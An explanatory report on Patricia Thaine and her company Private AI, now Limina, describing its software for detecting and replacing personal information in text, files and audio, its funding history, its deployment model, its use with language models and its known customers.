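# Patricia Thaine and Private AI: finding and removing personal information in text, files and speech

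## Who is Patricia Thaine, and what is Private AI?

Patricia Thaine is a computer scientist who co-founded Private AI, a Toronto company now called Limina. The company sells software that finds personal information in text, documents, images and audio, and removes or replaces it. Its customers hold large amounts of this material and want to analyse it, share it or pass it to a language model without exposing the people it describes. Thaine was chief executive until 2025 and now chairs the company.

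### The problem and its vocabulary

A doctor's note might read: "Maria Keller, 54, a schoolteacher from Burlington, Vermont, came in on 3 March with chest pain. Takes bisoprolol. Call her on 802-555-0143." The hospital might want a language model to search several years of these notes for patients whose doses look wrong. Maria Keller's identity is irrelevant to that task, but her name is in the middle of a sentence, so the hospital can't remove it by deleting a "name" column. Material without fixed fields, such as these notes, recorded calls, emails and scanned letters, is called unstructured data.

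Hospitals face this problem in ordinary research. Maier (2026) points out in *The Text Beside the Image* that when a hospital releases scans, most of the work to protect patients goes into the images, including removing facial features. The accompanying written report gets less attention, even though it contains the patient's name.

Keller's name and phone number are direct identifiers because each can point to one person alone. Her age, town, job and medication are quasi-identifiers, which identify her only in combination. Both kinds count as personally identifiable information, or PII. In its product documentation, Limina illustrates the second kind with a company that has 10,000 customers. Knowing that one of them lives in Delaware reveals little, but knowing that he is also male, Buddhist and Dutch and takes heart medication probably identifies him. Some invented but plausible figures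 show why. If 2 percent of the customers live in Delaware, that leaves 200 people, about 100 of them men. If one in a hundred of those men is Buddhist, only one customer is left, even without using his nationality or medication.

What counts as personal information also depends on the law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, while California's consumer privacy act also covers information about a household. The US health privacy law, HIPAA, protects health information tied to an identifiable person, which it calls protected health information (PHI). Keller's chest pain is PHI as long as the note can be traced to her.

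De-identification is the general term for removing or replacing identifying details. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining de-identification*, defines it by its result, so nobody should be able to link the altered records to the people they describe. Rijo adds that the purpose is more legal than technical, because privacy law regulates data that identifies a person. Limina instead defines de-identification by the activity, as obscuring information that might reveal someone's identity. A tool that hides nine out of ten patients' names could meet Limina's definition but not Rijo's, because the tenth patient's name is still readable.

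There are several ways to remove personal details. Redaction deletes a detail or covers it with a label, so that the note begins "NAME, AGE, a schoolteacher from LOCATION". Pseudonymization gives Keller the same stand-in, such as Patient 4417, in every note about her, and the hospital keeps a separate table that links the number back to her. Researchers can then follow one patient through ten years of notes, which they cannot do if every patient is labeled NAME. However, anyone who gets hold of the table can identify the patients. Synthetic replacement swaps a detail for an invented one that fits the context, so Maria Keller might become Ruth Adler.

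Language models increase the privacy risk in two ways. A hospital that uses an outside provider's model sends the notes out of its own systems. And a model trained on the notes may memorize parts of them and repeat them to strangers. Limina cites ScatterLab's chatbot Lee-Luda, which was trained on intimate conversations and began to repeat details from them, including home addresses, when it talked with other people. Thaine described the same danger in BetaKit's *Toronto-based Private AI’s language redaction tool attracts $3.15 million in seed funding* in 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared.

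### Thaine's research and the founding of the company

Thaine came to the subject from computational linguistics. A biography published by MIT Technology Review for one of its events describes Thaine as a doctoral candidate in computer science at the University of Toronto, on leave, who researches privacy-preserving natural language processing, which means analysing language by computer without exposing the people who wrote it or appear in it. Within that field, Thaine focused on applied cryptography and re-identification risk, the chance that someone can identify a person from data meant to be de-identified. Thaine also researched computational methods for deciphering lost languages, had worked at McGill University's Language Development Lab and the Public Health Agency of Canada, and is co-inventor of one US patent.

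According to BetaKit, Private AI began in 2017 with a plan to let people search encrypted data without typing in every keyword. A couple of financial institutions were interested, but Thaine concluded that the idea would not grow as large as the founders wanted. The founders went back to research in 2018. In 2019 they began asking what the market needed, and concluded that developers had no easy way to build privacy into their software.

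The pivot from encryption to de-identification was a substantial change. Encryption hides a whole document from anyone without the key, while de-identification removes the details that identify people and leaves the rest readable. This suits a company that wants to analyse its own records or train a model on them, since a person or program has to read the text. But the software must recognise every detail that could identify somebody, and it can miss some, a kind of error that encryption does not have.

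Private AI (2021) gave a slightly different account of its origins, in which the founders were experimenting with prototype browser extensions and apps when they saw how easily most software leaked data and how hard it was to add safeguards, so they built a tool to redact sensitive information from text. The two stories are compatible, and the second may describe what happened between 2018 and 2019. In a 2023 interview, TechFinitive's *Patricia Thaine, Private AI*, Thaine leaves out the earlier period and dates the company's start to 2019 and its first customer to October 2020. So 2019 is the right founding date for the present business, which followed about two years of work on something else.

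Thaine co-founded Private AI with Pieter Luitjens and Gerald Penn. Luitjens, the chief technology officer, has a master's degree in engineering from Toronto and previously worked on software for Mercedes-Benz. Private AI says he specializes in fitting machine-learning models onto hardware with limited resources, which is useful because the company's software runs on its customers' own machines. Penn, a professor of computer science at Toronto, was the first chief science officer. He had left that post by November 2022, when BetaKit's *Private AI secures $10.7 million CAD to protect personal data* described him as the former chief science officer.

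Thaine's case for the business rested on a gap in companies' legal compliance. An organisation has to know where personal information is before it can protect it, and Thaine told TechFinitive that nobody was locating it in the 80 to 90 percent of collected data that is unstructured. HLTH's *How Limina Is Making Sensitive Health Data Safe for AI* (2026), the summary of a podcast interview with Thaine, gives the same range three years later, but for healthcare data alone. Neither page gives a source. The range is probably best read as a rule of thumb that most of what organisations store is unstructured, since the exact share is unknown.

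### Funding

Private AI has announced three rounds of investment, which come to US$11.45 million.

| Round | Date | Amount (US$) | Lead investors | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | June 2020 | 300,000 | Differential Ventures and Forum Ventures (the only two reported) | None reported |
| Seed | September 2021 | 3.15 million | M12 and Forum Ventures | Improve the product, win customers in Canada and abroad, double the staff from 10 to 20 |
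| Series A | November 2022 | 8 million | BDC Capital | Build a self-service platform, detect PII in files such as PDFs, generate risk profiles, expand in Europe |

The pre-seed money arrived four months before the first customer, so it presumably paid for building the product. Forum Ventures, then called Acceleprise, also put the founders through a 16-week accelerator programme, its managing director Jonah Midanik told BetaKit.

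M12, Microsoft's venture fund, co-led the seed round, which is why biographies of Thaine call the company "Microsoft-backed". Yet Thaine told TechFinitive that Private AI's main competitors include Microsoft's own PII tool, Presidio, along with services from Amazon and Google. Differential Ventures invested again, and the new backers included Shasta Ventures, Hyperplane Venture Capital, the astronaut Chris Hadfield and Parliament Angels, a group of early Twilio employees. Twilio sells ready-made communications functions that developers can add to an app with little code, and Thaine wanted to build a "Twilio for privacy". The round brought total funding to $3.45 million, according to Private AI.

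The Series A closed on 1 November 2022, and the company announced it on 17 November. BDC's *Private AI* confirms that BDC Capital, the investment arm of BDC, a Canadian bank for entrepreneurs, invested through its Thrive Venture Fund. BDC had launched the C$500 million fund two months earlier to support women entrepreneurs and investors. M12, Differential, Forum, Shasta and Parliament Angels invested again. By then, BetaKit reported, Private AI had 25 staff across Canada, Germany, India, Portugal and the United Kingdom, slightly more than the 20 it had planned for when it raised the seed money.

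In its 2021 announcement, Private AI reported that revenue had risen sixfold since January. In *Perfecting privacy* (2022), it claimed 80 percent growth "quarter over quarter in the last 18 months". Taken literally, that means a 34-fold increase over six quarters. Such growth is possible for a company that had its first customer in late 2020, but it depends heavily on how small the starting figure was, and Private AI declined to disclose its financials. The investors came back for a second round, which is somewhat better evidence that the business was working, since they had reason to look at the accounts.

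There is no sign of a later round. The podcast interview series behind *From Research to Revenue* puts the total raised at $11 million, which matches the three rounds in the table. Thaine's biography on HLTH in April 2026 still lists the Series A as the company's latest financing, more than three years after it closed. The company may have funded itself from revenue since then, or it may have borrowed or raised money without announcing it.

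### A new chief executive, a turn to healthcare and a new name

On 15 August 2025, Private AI announced that Jonathan Niednagel was its new chief executive. He has more than two decades of experience in expanding software companies, leading sales and marketing teams and advising start-ups (Graciano, 2025, *Private AI Welcomes Jonathan Niednagel as CEO*). The same day, the company announced that it had shifted its focus to healthcare and life sciences (Graciano, 2025, *PAI Goes All In on Healthcare and Life Sciences*).

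She explained the shift by saying that experts in hospitals, digital health companies and contract research organisations (firms that run clinical trials for drug makers) work with only 20 percent of the available information, while the other 80 percent lies unused in unstructured form. The familiar estimate that most health data is unstructured does not show that most of it goes unused, since doctors read notes and discharge letters every day. The more modest claim that researchers and software have trouble using such text at scale is easier to accept. The shift also makes commercial sense. Health records contain many quasi-identifiers, the law protects them strictly, and many health systems refuse to send them to an outside cloud service, so a tool that runs on the customer's own machines has an advantage in this market.

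A year after this shift, Limina's press release *What Japan's Enterprises Know About AI* (2026) advertised the company's sales in Japan not only to pharmaceutical customers but also to financial services, automotive, government, legal and media customers.

Neither August 2025 announcement mentions what Thaine would do next, but by 27 April 2026 HLTH was introducing her as co-founder and chair. She most likely became chair when Niednagel took over. Older biographies, including MIT Technology Review's, still call her chief executive. So does a Private AI management page, which misspells Niednagel's name and lists him as chief operating officer. Either he held that job before his promotion or the company only partly updated the page.

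The company changed its name after it changed its chief executive. According to HLTH's summary, Thaine said that the name "Private AI" kept attracting requests for on-premises large language models, meaning chatbots and similar systems that an organisation runs on its own computers. The company does not make those. The confusion is understandable, because "private AI" naturally describes such a system and the company's software does run on its customers' computers. In 2023 it had also launched PrivateGPT, which removes personal information from a prompt before the prompt reaches a language model. Someone who knew only the product's name could well have taken it for a language model.

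Private AI changed its name to Limina sometime between August 2025 and late April 2026. Graciano was still writing "Private AI" and "PAI" in August 2025, and on 27 April 2026 HLTH called the company Limina, "formerly known as Private AI". A 2026 copyright line under the old name in Private AI's *Configuration & Operations* is weak evidence that the change came in the first months of 2026, because many websites update the year in such lines automatically.

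## How does the software find and replace personal information?

Private AI built its software on models that learn to recognise personal details from context. The usual alternative is the regular expression, or regex, a written pattern that matches strings of a fixed form. A regex for payment cards might look for four groups of four digits with at most a space or a hyphen between them, and it will find "4567 1325 9081 2246" anywhere in a document. Private AI argues against regexes on the grounds that people rarely speak or write so neatly.

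### The case against fixed patterns

In a 2023 brochure, Private AI gives the example of a customer reading out a card number over the phone. The agent asks for the first four digits of the card and the customer says "4567", then the agent asks for the next four and the customer says "1325", and so on. The transcript contains all sixteen digits, but the agent's words separate the blocks, so a regex that looks for an unbroken card number finds nothing. A looser pattern that accepts any four-digit number would catch the blocks, but also every year, PIN and Australian postcode in the call. A trained model can use the surrounding words, such as "the first four digits of the card" and "the next four", to recognize 4567 and 1325 as parts of the same card number.

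Numbers are harder to find in speech transcripts, because speech recognition often mixes words and digits, as in "one two three 4 5 six 7". Private AI's *Contact Centers, Chat, and Email* uses this example to argue that the Luhn check, a calculation that tests whether a string of digits could be a valid card number, also fails on transcripts. The check needs the whole number in digits, and a single wrong digit makes it fail. A tool that relies on it to confirm matches would therefore dismiss a slightly misheard card number as a false alarm.

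Names have no fixed form, and some have other meanings. "Paris" can also be a city, and "June" a month. Private AI's *Natural Language v. Regex* shows that numbers can be ambiguous too, contrasting "call 911!" with "a nice 911", which is a car. A rule-based tool can look names up in a list, but a misspelled or misheard name won't be on it. Private AI's *The Hidden PII Detection Crisis* (2025) cites typos and transcription errors as reasons to prefer trained models.

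Some outside support for the argument about context comes from a task other than finding PII. Ralevski, Taiyab and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Abstract Complex Social Determinants of Health*, searched the medical notes of pregnant women for signs of unstable housing. Their regexes found 65 percent of the relevant notes, while OpenAI's GPT-4 found 92 percent and raised fewer false alarms. The regexes did worse partly because abbreviations for housing terms have other meanings in medicine. For example, "RV" can mean "recreational vehicle" or "review".

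A programmer could address part of this criticism by adding rules. Code could remove the agent's words, change "six" to "6" and join the blocks into a sixteen-digit string that the regex would match. But each language would need its own version, and the code might still fail when a customer says "sorry, that last one was a seven". The company's argument is therefore strong for calls and free text, but much weaker for records in a standard format.

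### Where rules still help

Email addresses, IP addresses and many national ID numbers do have a fixed form, and a regex finds them cheaply and gives the same answer every time. Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection*, tested whether rules and a language model work better together. Their system, RECAP, covers 13 combinations of language and country, including Hindi in India and Polish in Poland, for which little labelled training data is public. It works in three phases:

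1. Regexes look for fixed-format details, with separate patterns for each country's ID numbers. OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the same text for names, addresses, usernames and passwords.
2. Where several regexes match the same digits, GPT-4o reads the context and picks one label.
3. A rule removes matches that sit inside longer ones, such as the "24" in "24 Lincoln Avenue" that a regex took for an age. GPT-4o then checks the remaining ages and card security codes against the neighbouring sentences.

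The researchers compared RECAP with GPT-4o alone and with ready-made models for named entity recognition (NER), which find and label names, places and similar items in text. Recall is the share of the PII that a system finds, precision is the share of its finds that are PII, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The figures are weighted averages over all 13 locales.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
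|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made NER models | 0.395 | 0.362 | 0.360 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.795 | 0.437 | 0.558 |
| RECAP | 0.729 | 0.605 | 0.657 |

RECAP found far more personal information than GPT-4o alone, with some loss of precision. But after the first phase, its F1 was only 0.511, lower than GPT-4o's score without any regexes. Adding rules helped only once the language model had sorted out the false and conflicting matches, so the result supports both the use of rules and Private AI's point about context.

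The study has several weaknesses. Experts wrote the roughly 1,500 test texts and inserted invented PII, which may be easier to find than real PII. The NER models used only broad labels such as person and place, so they had little chance of doing well on a list of more than 300 types. Even so, the Vietnamese model scored higher than RECAP, 0.694 to 0.571. RECAP also missed about two in five details, though the scoring counted a partly covered address as a miss. GPT-4o is now an old model, and regexes might help a current one less. Rajgarhia and colleagues did not test Private AI's models, but their result is a reason to doubt the general principle behind "No Rules and Regexes", a slogan from Private AI's *The Privacy Layer for Call & Contact Centers*.

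### From input to labelled text

A customer sends text or a file to the software, which is packaged as a container and runs on the customer's own machines. If the input is a scan or a recording, the software first turns it into text. A model then marks each personal detail with its position, type and a confidence score. In the example in Limina's *Customizing Redaction*, a caller to an invented airline gives her name as Nessa Jonsson and then spells it out. The software labels both versions as names, with scores of 0.903 and 0.907.

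Limina advertises that its software finds "over 50" types of personal information. Limina's *Supported Entity Types* lists 58 standard types, from passport numbers and diagnoses to zodiac signs, plus 13 beta types that work only in English. The payment card type includes card numbers that don't have sixteen digits, such as American Express numbers, and the last four digits on their own.

By default, the program looks for every standard type of personal information, including "drug" and "dose". It would therefore remove the details the hospital needs to find patients on the wrong dose. The hospital can switch those two types off, but a rare drug left in the text could then help to identify someone.

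The software handles 53 languages by the count in Limina's *Supported Languages*. Fourteen have "core" support, for which Limina has the most training data and promises the highest accuracy, and 39 have "extended" support. The same list records the version that introduced each language:

- Version 1.0.0 handled only English.
- By version 2.3.0 there were seven languages, with the addition of French, German, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Korean.
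- Version 2.10.0 added 32 more in one step.
- By version 3.4.1 there were 52, the number Private AI advertised in 2023.

The versions are undated, but support for seven languages probably dates from around 2021, between the first customer in late 2020 and the 52 languages of 2023. The number of languages has almost stopped growing since version 3.4.1, with only Georgian added. Only eighteen of the languages work with audio, and only ten with files such as PDFs. The program can process an Arabic letter as typed text, for example, but does not officially support it as a PDF.

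### Linking repeated mentions

Next, the program works out which mentions refer to the same person or thing, a step called coreference resolution. By default, it uses a set of string-matching rules. In the airline example, these rules link "Nessa Jonsson" to the spelled-out version of the name, but treat "Icarus Airways Customer Service" and "Icarus" as two organisations. Limina also offers a neural network, which correctly treats these as one organisation but fails to link the caller's name to the spelled-out version. Running both methods together gets every link right in this example. But the neural network links only names and organisations in English, and Limina advises against using it on texts longer than a few hundred words, a length that many hospital discharge summaries exceed.

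The program normally links mentions only within a single request. If a hospital sends Maria Keller's notes separately, she might be NAME_1 in the March notes and NAME_3 in the April notes, where NAME_1 is her sister. Researchers who want to follow her over ten years have to either send the notes together and switch on linking across the batch, or keep their own table of stand-ins.

### Masks, markers and invented details

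The program can then replace each detail in one of three ways. The table shows each way applied to an invented sentence, assuming the hospital has chosen to keep drug names.

| Option | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Maria Keller of Burlington takes bisoprolol. Call Maria Keller on 802-555-0143. |
| Mask | ############ of ########## takes bisoprolol. Call ############ on ############. |
| Numbered marker | NAME_1 of LOCATION_CITY_1 takes bisoprolol. Call NAME_1 on PHONE_NUMBER_1. |
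| Synthetic text | Ruth Adler of Concord takes bisoprolol. Call Ruth Adler on 603-555-0172. |

The mask reveals only the length of each detail, though even that would help someone with a list of possible patients. The marker reveals the type of detail and shows that both sentences concern the same woman. The synthetic version reads like an ordinary note.

The altered text does not contain the original details under any of the three options. But the program's full response always lists each original detail beside its replacement, so a hospital that stores the response can reverse the changes.

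Restoring names in a language model's reply is harder, because the reply is new text and the recorded positions no longer apply. Limina has a separate function, "Reidentify Text", that puts the removed details back into the reply. Numbered markers work best for this, because each one stands for a single detail and is unlikely to occur by chance. Masks don't work, because twelve hash signs could stand for Maria Keller or her phone number. Synthetic names can work, unless the model shortens "Ruth Adler" to "Ms Adler" or the reply mentions a real Ruth Adler.

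Numbered markers count as pseudonymization as long as the hospital keeps the list that links them to the originals. Synthetic names also count if the program uses them consistently. Masks are redaction because they don't give each person a distinct replacement. Destroying the list and the original notes would prevent anyone from looking Keller up, but the quasi-identifiers left in the text could still identify her.

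### PDFs, office files, images, audio and medical scans

For PDFs, the default method turns each page into an image, covers the personal details with blurred or black boxes and builds a new PDF from the images. Limina removes attachments and any invisible text layer in the original. This avoids the common mistake of drawing a black box over a name but leaving the text underneath, where a reader can copy it. If the customer asks for a searchable file, the program adds a new text layer without the personal details.

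The alternative, which Limina's *Processing PDF Files, Standard versus Enhanced* calls "enhanced" processing, puts the replacements directly into the document's text and removes attachments and metadata. However, Limina warns that if a customer chooses to keep hyperlinks, the program does not check them, so a name or email address inside a link stays in the file.

The program reads text in images with optical character recognition (OCR) and covers what is personal. It can also cover certain visual objects. Private AI rates the accuracy of its built-in OCR engine as only "medium", and customers can choose a Microsoft Azure engine instead. In Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, the program redacts the pictures it can read and replaces the others with a black placeholder, according to Limina's *Supported File Types*. The customer may lose a harmless chart, but no unchecked picture stays in the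 file.

For audio, the program transcribes the recording, looks for personal details in the transcript and uses the timestamps to bleep them out. Limina's *Processing Audio Files* also describes an optional step that distorts the pitch of the recording. The weak point is the transcript, because if the speech recognition turns "Keller" into "cellar", the detector has no name to find and the name stays audible in the recording.

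Hospitals store scans in a format called DICOM, which combines the image with data about the patient and the machine. Limina's support for it is still in beta and covers only two-dimensional images, so a customer has to split a 3D scan into slices. The program checks most of the text fields and masks writing on the image, such as the scan date or the operator's name. It doesn't change the scan itself, so it doesn't remove the facial features that hospitals take out before they release head scans.

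The program also passes a long list of fields through unchecked because it assumes they never contain PII. Limina's *Processing DCM/DICOM Files* includes the image's creation date and the study's unique ID number in that list. This is hard to defend, because the creation date will often be the scan date that the program masks on the picture, and anyone with access to the hospital's archive could use the study ID to look up the patient. A hospital that wants to publish scans would need another tool to clean those fields.

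### Does synthetic text hide mistakes and stay useful?

Private AI's 2023 brochure claimed that with synthetic replacement, if the software misses a detail, telling real from synthetic data is "nearly impossible". The reasoning is sound up to a point. Suppose a set of notes contains 200 names and the software misses ten. If the other 190 are masked, a reader knows that the ten still showing are real. If the 190 are replaced with invented names, a name picked at random has a one in twenty chance of being real.

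That protects against a reader who is browsing, but much less against one who is looking for a particular person. A search for an unusual surname would still find the note, and the software is unlikely to have invented that surname by chance. A missed phone number is even easier to test, because the reader can call it.

The invented details also have to be convincing, and Limina's own examples vary in quality. In a French sample, the program turned a set of map coordinates into "20 9sn.10 N ec 15.5 S", which is clearly not a real position. If most replacements looked like that, readers could guess that any well-formed coordinates were real. In the airline example, the program detected "COVID" as a medical condition and replaced it with "COVID". That is harmless for such a common illness, but the same error would leave a rare diagnosis in the text.

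The other claim was that synthetic text keeps the data useful for training models on tasks such as sentiment analysis. The housing study is a related test, because Ralevski and colleagues also ran GPT-4 on de-identified copies of 539 notes from Providence, a US health system. Providence had made the copies with several machine-learning models and regexes, which replaced places and shifted dates. The result is therefore evidence about this kind of replacement in general, not about Limina's tool in particular.

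After de-identification, GPT-4's recall for notes that mentioned housing at all fell from 0.781 to 0.704. Its recall for current housing instability fell from 0.906 to 0.812, which means it missed 19 percent of those notes instead of 9 percent. Precision rose slightly in both cases, which the researchers attributed to GPT-4's answers varying slightly between runs. Some of the fall in recall may also be chance, but the researchers traced specific errors to the replacements. De-identification had replaced some patients' home towns with medical facilities and one with a jail, and GPT-4 sometimes classified these patients as unstably housed or missed the mention of housing. Shifted dates made some past housing problems look current. When the researchers left the dates unchanged, recall for current instability rose only to 0.834, so the date shifts explain at most a small part of the loss.

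Limina says that its synthetic details fit the surrounding context, which should keep the software from replacing a town with a jail. But in the French sample, it replaced a bay in Polynesia with a railway station in Memphis. In a note about where a patient was staying, that change could suggest that she was homeless. A numbered marker such as LOCATION_CITY_1 would at least have correctly shown GPT-4 that the patient lived in a city, although the study did not test markers.

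## Where does the software run, and who uses it?

Limina's software normally runs inside the customer's computer systems. Thaine argues that if a hospital uses an outside service to remove names from its notes, it has to send that service every name first. In her 2026 interview with HLTH, she said this alone rules out cloud services for many health systems.

The argument for running the software in-house is more about control than law. HIPAA allows a US hospital to send PHI to an outside company that signs a contract to protect it, but the notes could leak from each extra company that receives them. Even "in-house" software may run on rented machines. A hospital that runs it in its Amazon cloud account avoids giving the notes to one more company, but Amazon still hosts them.

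### One note's path through the container

To process Maria Keller's note, one of the hospital's programs would send it over the internal network to the container, which would find the personal details and return the altered text with a list of the originals and their replacements.

According to Private AI's *Privacy Statement* (2023), the container holds the text in memory for a few seconds and then deletes it. Limina has tested requests of up to 500,000 characters, or about 100,000 English words. A request that size could probably hold many years of Keller's notes, if the hospital sends them together to keep her markers consistent.

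Limina also promises that "no data leaves your environment", which is not quite true. The container contacts Limina's servers to check the licence when it handles its first request, and then at intervals set by the subscription. While in use, it also sends usage statistics every five minutes to Amberflo, an outside metering service. Limina's *Running the Container* states that none of these messages contain customer data, so the promise seems to hold for the notes, but not for information about how much the hospital uses the software.

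More detailed reporting is off by default. If the hospital turns on a setting, the container sends Limina total counts for each type of personal detail. The company could then learn that the hospital's texts contained 40,000 names, but not whose they were. Limina's *Reporting Integration* describes another option that records counts for each text, such as two names and one occupation. Those records go to a Logstash server, a log-collecting program that the hospital can run itself.

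A hospital's network staff can check some of this themselves by blocking all outgoing traffic from the container except to the licensing and metering addresses, then monitoring how much data leaves. A large outflow while the container is processing notes would be a warning sign.

Graciano (2025), in *Private AI to Redefine Enterprise Data Privacy and Compliance with NVIDIA*, advertised "air-gapped deployment", which means running the software on a network with no outside connection. The standard container can't do that if it has to reach a licence server. Limina can deliver the software as an encrypted file, which solves the problem of downloading it but not the licence check. The company may offer a different licence for isolated networks, but a buyer would need to confirm this with the company.

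The hospital can also send out text to get the software's mistakes corrected. Customers can't retrain the models themselves, so if the container keeps missing the hospital's own style of record number, the hospital can send Limina five to ten examples and receive an adjusted model. It should invent those examples, because real ones would disclose patient data. Limina criticizes regexes but lets customers add their own, so the hospital could instead write one for the record number and add it to a list of things the software must always remove.

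### Hardware and upkeep

The container comes in one version for ordinary processors (CPUs) and another for machines with an Nvidia graphics card (GPU). The requirements below are from Limina's *Prerequisites and System Requirements*.

| | CPU version | GPU version |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Most customers | Billions of requests or terabytes of data a month |
| Minimum | Any Intel or AMD processor, 7.5 GB of free memory, 50 GB of disk | Intel or AMD processor, 28 GB of free memory, Nvidia card with 16 GB of its own memory, 100 GB of disk |
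| Recommended for text | Recent Intel server processor, 16 GB of memory | Nvidia T4 card, 32 GB of memory |
| Recommended for all features | Same processor, 64 GB of memory | Same card, 64 GB of memory |
| Recommended simultaneous requests | 1 | 16 |

An ordinary office computer can meet the minimum requirements for the CPU version. Limina says it compressed the models and hand-coded parts of the software to run about 25 times faster than a standard system of the same type, though it doesn't identify that system. A newer GPU version with enhanced synthetic replacement needs more powerful hardware, and Limina recommends a card with at least 24 GB of memory.

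Limina puts the typical computing cost at a few hundred US dollars a month for the CPU version, and about $1,000 for customers who process more than a billion items. It doesn't say whether an item is a word or a request. The $1,000 figure can't apply to its largest deployment, which used 400 containers with graphics cards, because that would be only $2.50 per container. Neither figure appears to include the licence fee.

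The customer also has to maintain the system. Its staff need Docker or a similar program to run the container, and Limina recommends that they keep their own copy of the software and monitor whether it is working. Each monthly release includes the models, so a customer that doesn't install new releases keeps the old models and their errors. Thaine told HLTH that a mature operation needs statisticians, lawyers, product teams and people responsible for data governance as well as technical staff.

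### The hosted alternative

On 1 May 2024, the company launched a cloud API, which customers' programs can call over the internet. Thaine said that developers struggle to manage infrastructure and keep up with security threats and regulation (Graciano, 2024, *Private AI Launches Cloud API to Streamline Data Privacy*). With the API, they pay only for what they use, and the company runs and updates the software.

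However, the customer has to send its original text to the company, which is the disclosure Thaine warns about. The API makes most sense for trying out the product or for text the customer would be willing to give an outside supplier anyway.

The contract matters more for the hosted service than for the container. Under the hosted-service terms of Private AI (2024), the client owns the data it sends but allows the company to store, process and disclose it to produce aggregate data about volumes and usage. The company can use the aggregate data for any purpose. The terms also give the company and its subcontractors whatever rights in the client's data are "necessary or useful to perform or improve the Services". That wording seems broad enough to cover patient notes, although in the same clause the company tells clients to view their data through a usage report, so the drafters may have meant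 usage records. A hospital would want a narrower contract before sending any notes.

### Why remove personal details before using a language model?

One of Thaine's reasons is that a company that passes personal data to a model's provider can no longer determine how the provider stores and uses it, as she warned in Private AI's press release *Introducing PrivateGPT* (2023). The release cited a recent bug at OpenAI that had exposed users' chat histories. Thaine also said that the GDPR requires consent for every use of personal data, but consent is only one of six legal grounds for using it. Her main point doesn't depend on consent, because a company needs some legal ground to share the data and remains responsible for it.

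Her second reason is that models can memorize their training text. If the hospital trains a model on the original notes, removing personal details from prompts doesn't prevent this, so the hospital has to de-identify the training text as well.

Thaine also discussed leaks from embeddings in TWIML AI's *Ensuring Privacy for Any LLM with Patricia Thaine* (2025), a podcast episode sponsored by Forum Ventures, one of her company's investors. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a piece of text. A hospital might store one for every note so that a chatbot can find the relevant notes when a doctor asks a question. An attacker may be able to recover some of the information in the notes from these numbers. The hospital can reduce this risk by removing personal details from the notes before it computes the embeddings.

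### From prompt to restored answer

Limina's *LLM Prompt Redaction* explains how to use an outside model without sending it personal details:

1. The customer's program sends the user's prompt to the container.
2. The container replaces the personal details with numbered markers and returns the new prompt with a list of the originals.
3. The program keeps the list and sends only the new prompt to the model.
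4. The model writes an answer that contains the markers.
5. The program sends the answer and the list back to the container, which restores the original details.

The program can also specify to the container which model produced the answer, because models handle markers differently. By default, the container restores everything, but Limina's *Reidentify Text* describes a setting that keeps bank and card numbers hidden in the final answer.

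The default settings can remove too much from a prompt, just as they can from notes. If a doctor asks, "Is 10 mg of bisoprolol too much for Maria Keller, 54?", the model receives roughly "Is DOSE_1 of DRUG_1 too much for NAME_1, AGE_1?" and can't answer unless the hospital sets the software to keep the age, drug and dose. If the software misses a name, the provider receives it.

### PrivateGPT and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails

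The company launched PrivateGPT on 1 May 2023 to do this for ChatGPT. Users could choose which types of detail to filter, or turn the filter off. Private AI promised in *Unlock the Power of LLMs While Protecting Your Confidential Company Information* that PrivateGPT shared no data with any third party, "including Private AI".

The "PrivateGPT Headless" version ran on the customer's machines, so only the redacted prompt went to an outside model. The chatbot version, according to Private AI's September 2023 privacy statement, sent users' prompts to Microsoft's Azure cloud, by default to a server in North Carolina. The prompts stayed in memory there for a few seconds, and the company kept usage figures and the types of personal detail it found. Chatbot users therefore sent their original text to an outside service, much as cloud API customers would a year later.

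In February 2025, the company announced that its software worked with NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for checking a language model's inputs and outputs. NVIDIA's *Private AI Integration* lists three places where a developer can apply the software: the user's prompt, the model's answer, and any documents the system retrieves for the model. The developer can block text that contains personal details or mask the details. If the request to Private AI's software fails, the toolkit treats the text as if it contained personal details. This is safer, but an outage could stop a chatbot from working.

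The integration does less than PrivateGPT. In NVIDIA's example, masking replaces a name with a plain "NAME" label without a number, and NVIDIA describes no step for restoring the name. If a prompt named Keller and her sister, the model would receive two identical labels. The developer can also connect the toolkit to Private AI's cloud service instead of a local container, but then the original text still leaves the developer's premises.

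The integration is one of several options, though Graciano presented it as a way to "redefine" enterprise privacy. NVIDIA's *PII Detection* also covers Microsoft's Presidio and GLiNER. Like Limina, OpenAI offers local processing, through a PII filter that users can download for free and run on their own machines.

### Customers and distributors

Limina claims "dozens of customers", from start-ups to hospitals and Fortune 500 companies, and says that several each make billions of requests a month. Limina does not date this statement or name any customers in it. There is little public evidence about the customers whose names are known, and most of it comes from the company.

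The most prominent user is Providence, a US health system. HLTH's April 2026 summary of the interview with Thaine says that Providence has used the software "since the early days" to train chatbots for patients and doctors. Providence has a patient chatbot, Grace, that helps people book appointments, manage medication and deal with bills. In Axios' *Providence Health executive talks AI strategy and inbox pain* (2025), an executive said it reaches about 150,000 people a month. That makes the company's account plausible, but it doesn't confirm that Limina's software prepared Grace's training data.

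The evidence for Boehringer Ingelheim, a German drug maker, is weaker. Product Hunt's *Limina*, a promotional listing, includes the drug maker and Providence among the organisations that trust the product, but gives no details of how the drug maker uses it. The listing is undated, but it uses the new company name, so it can't be much more than a year old.

Tribble, which makes software for sales and marketing teams, is a customer that did speak publicly. Its chief executive, Sunil Rao, said in the May 2023 press release for PrivateGPT that Private AI helped Tribble protect customers' information and earn their trust. Private AI published this statement itself more than three years ago, and Rao gave no results.

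The most independent account comes from a former customer, the National Center for Health Statistics, part of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The center assessed Private AI's software as a way to remove personal information from text so that the CDC could share more of its data, including death certificates, survey responses and electronic health records. According to *PII detection using Private AI*, an entry in the US health department's inventory of AI projects, the licence expired after a year and the agency had no plans to renew it. The project ended in March 2024. The entry gives no reason or accuracy figures, so the cause could have been the software's performance, its price or a change of priorities.

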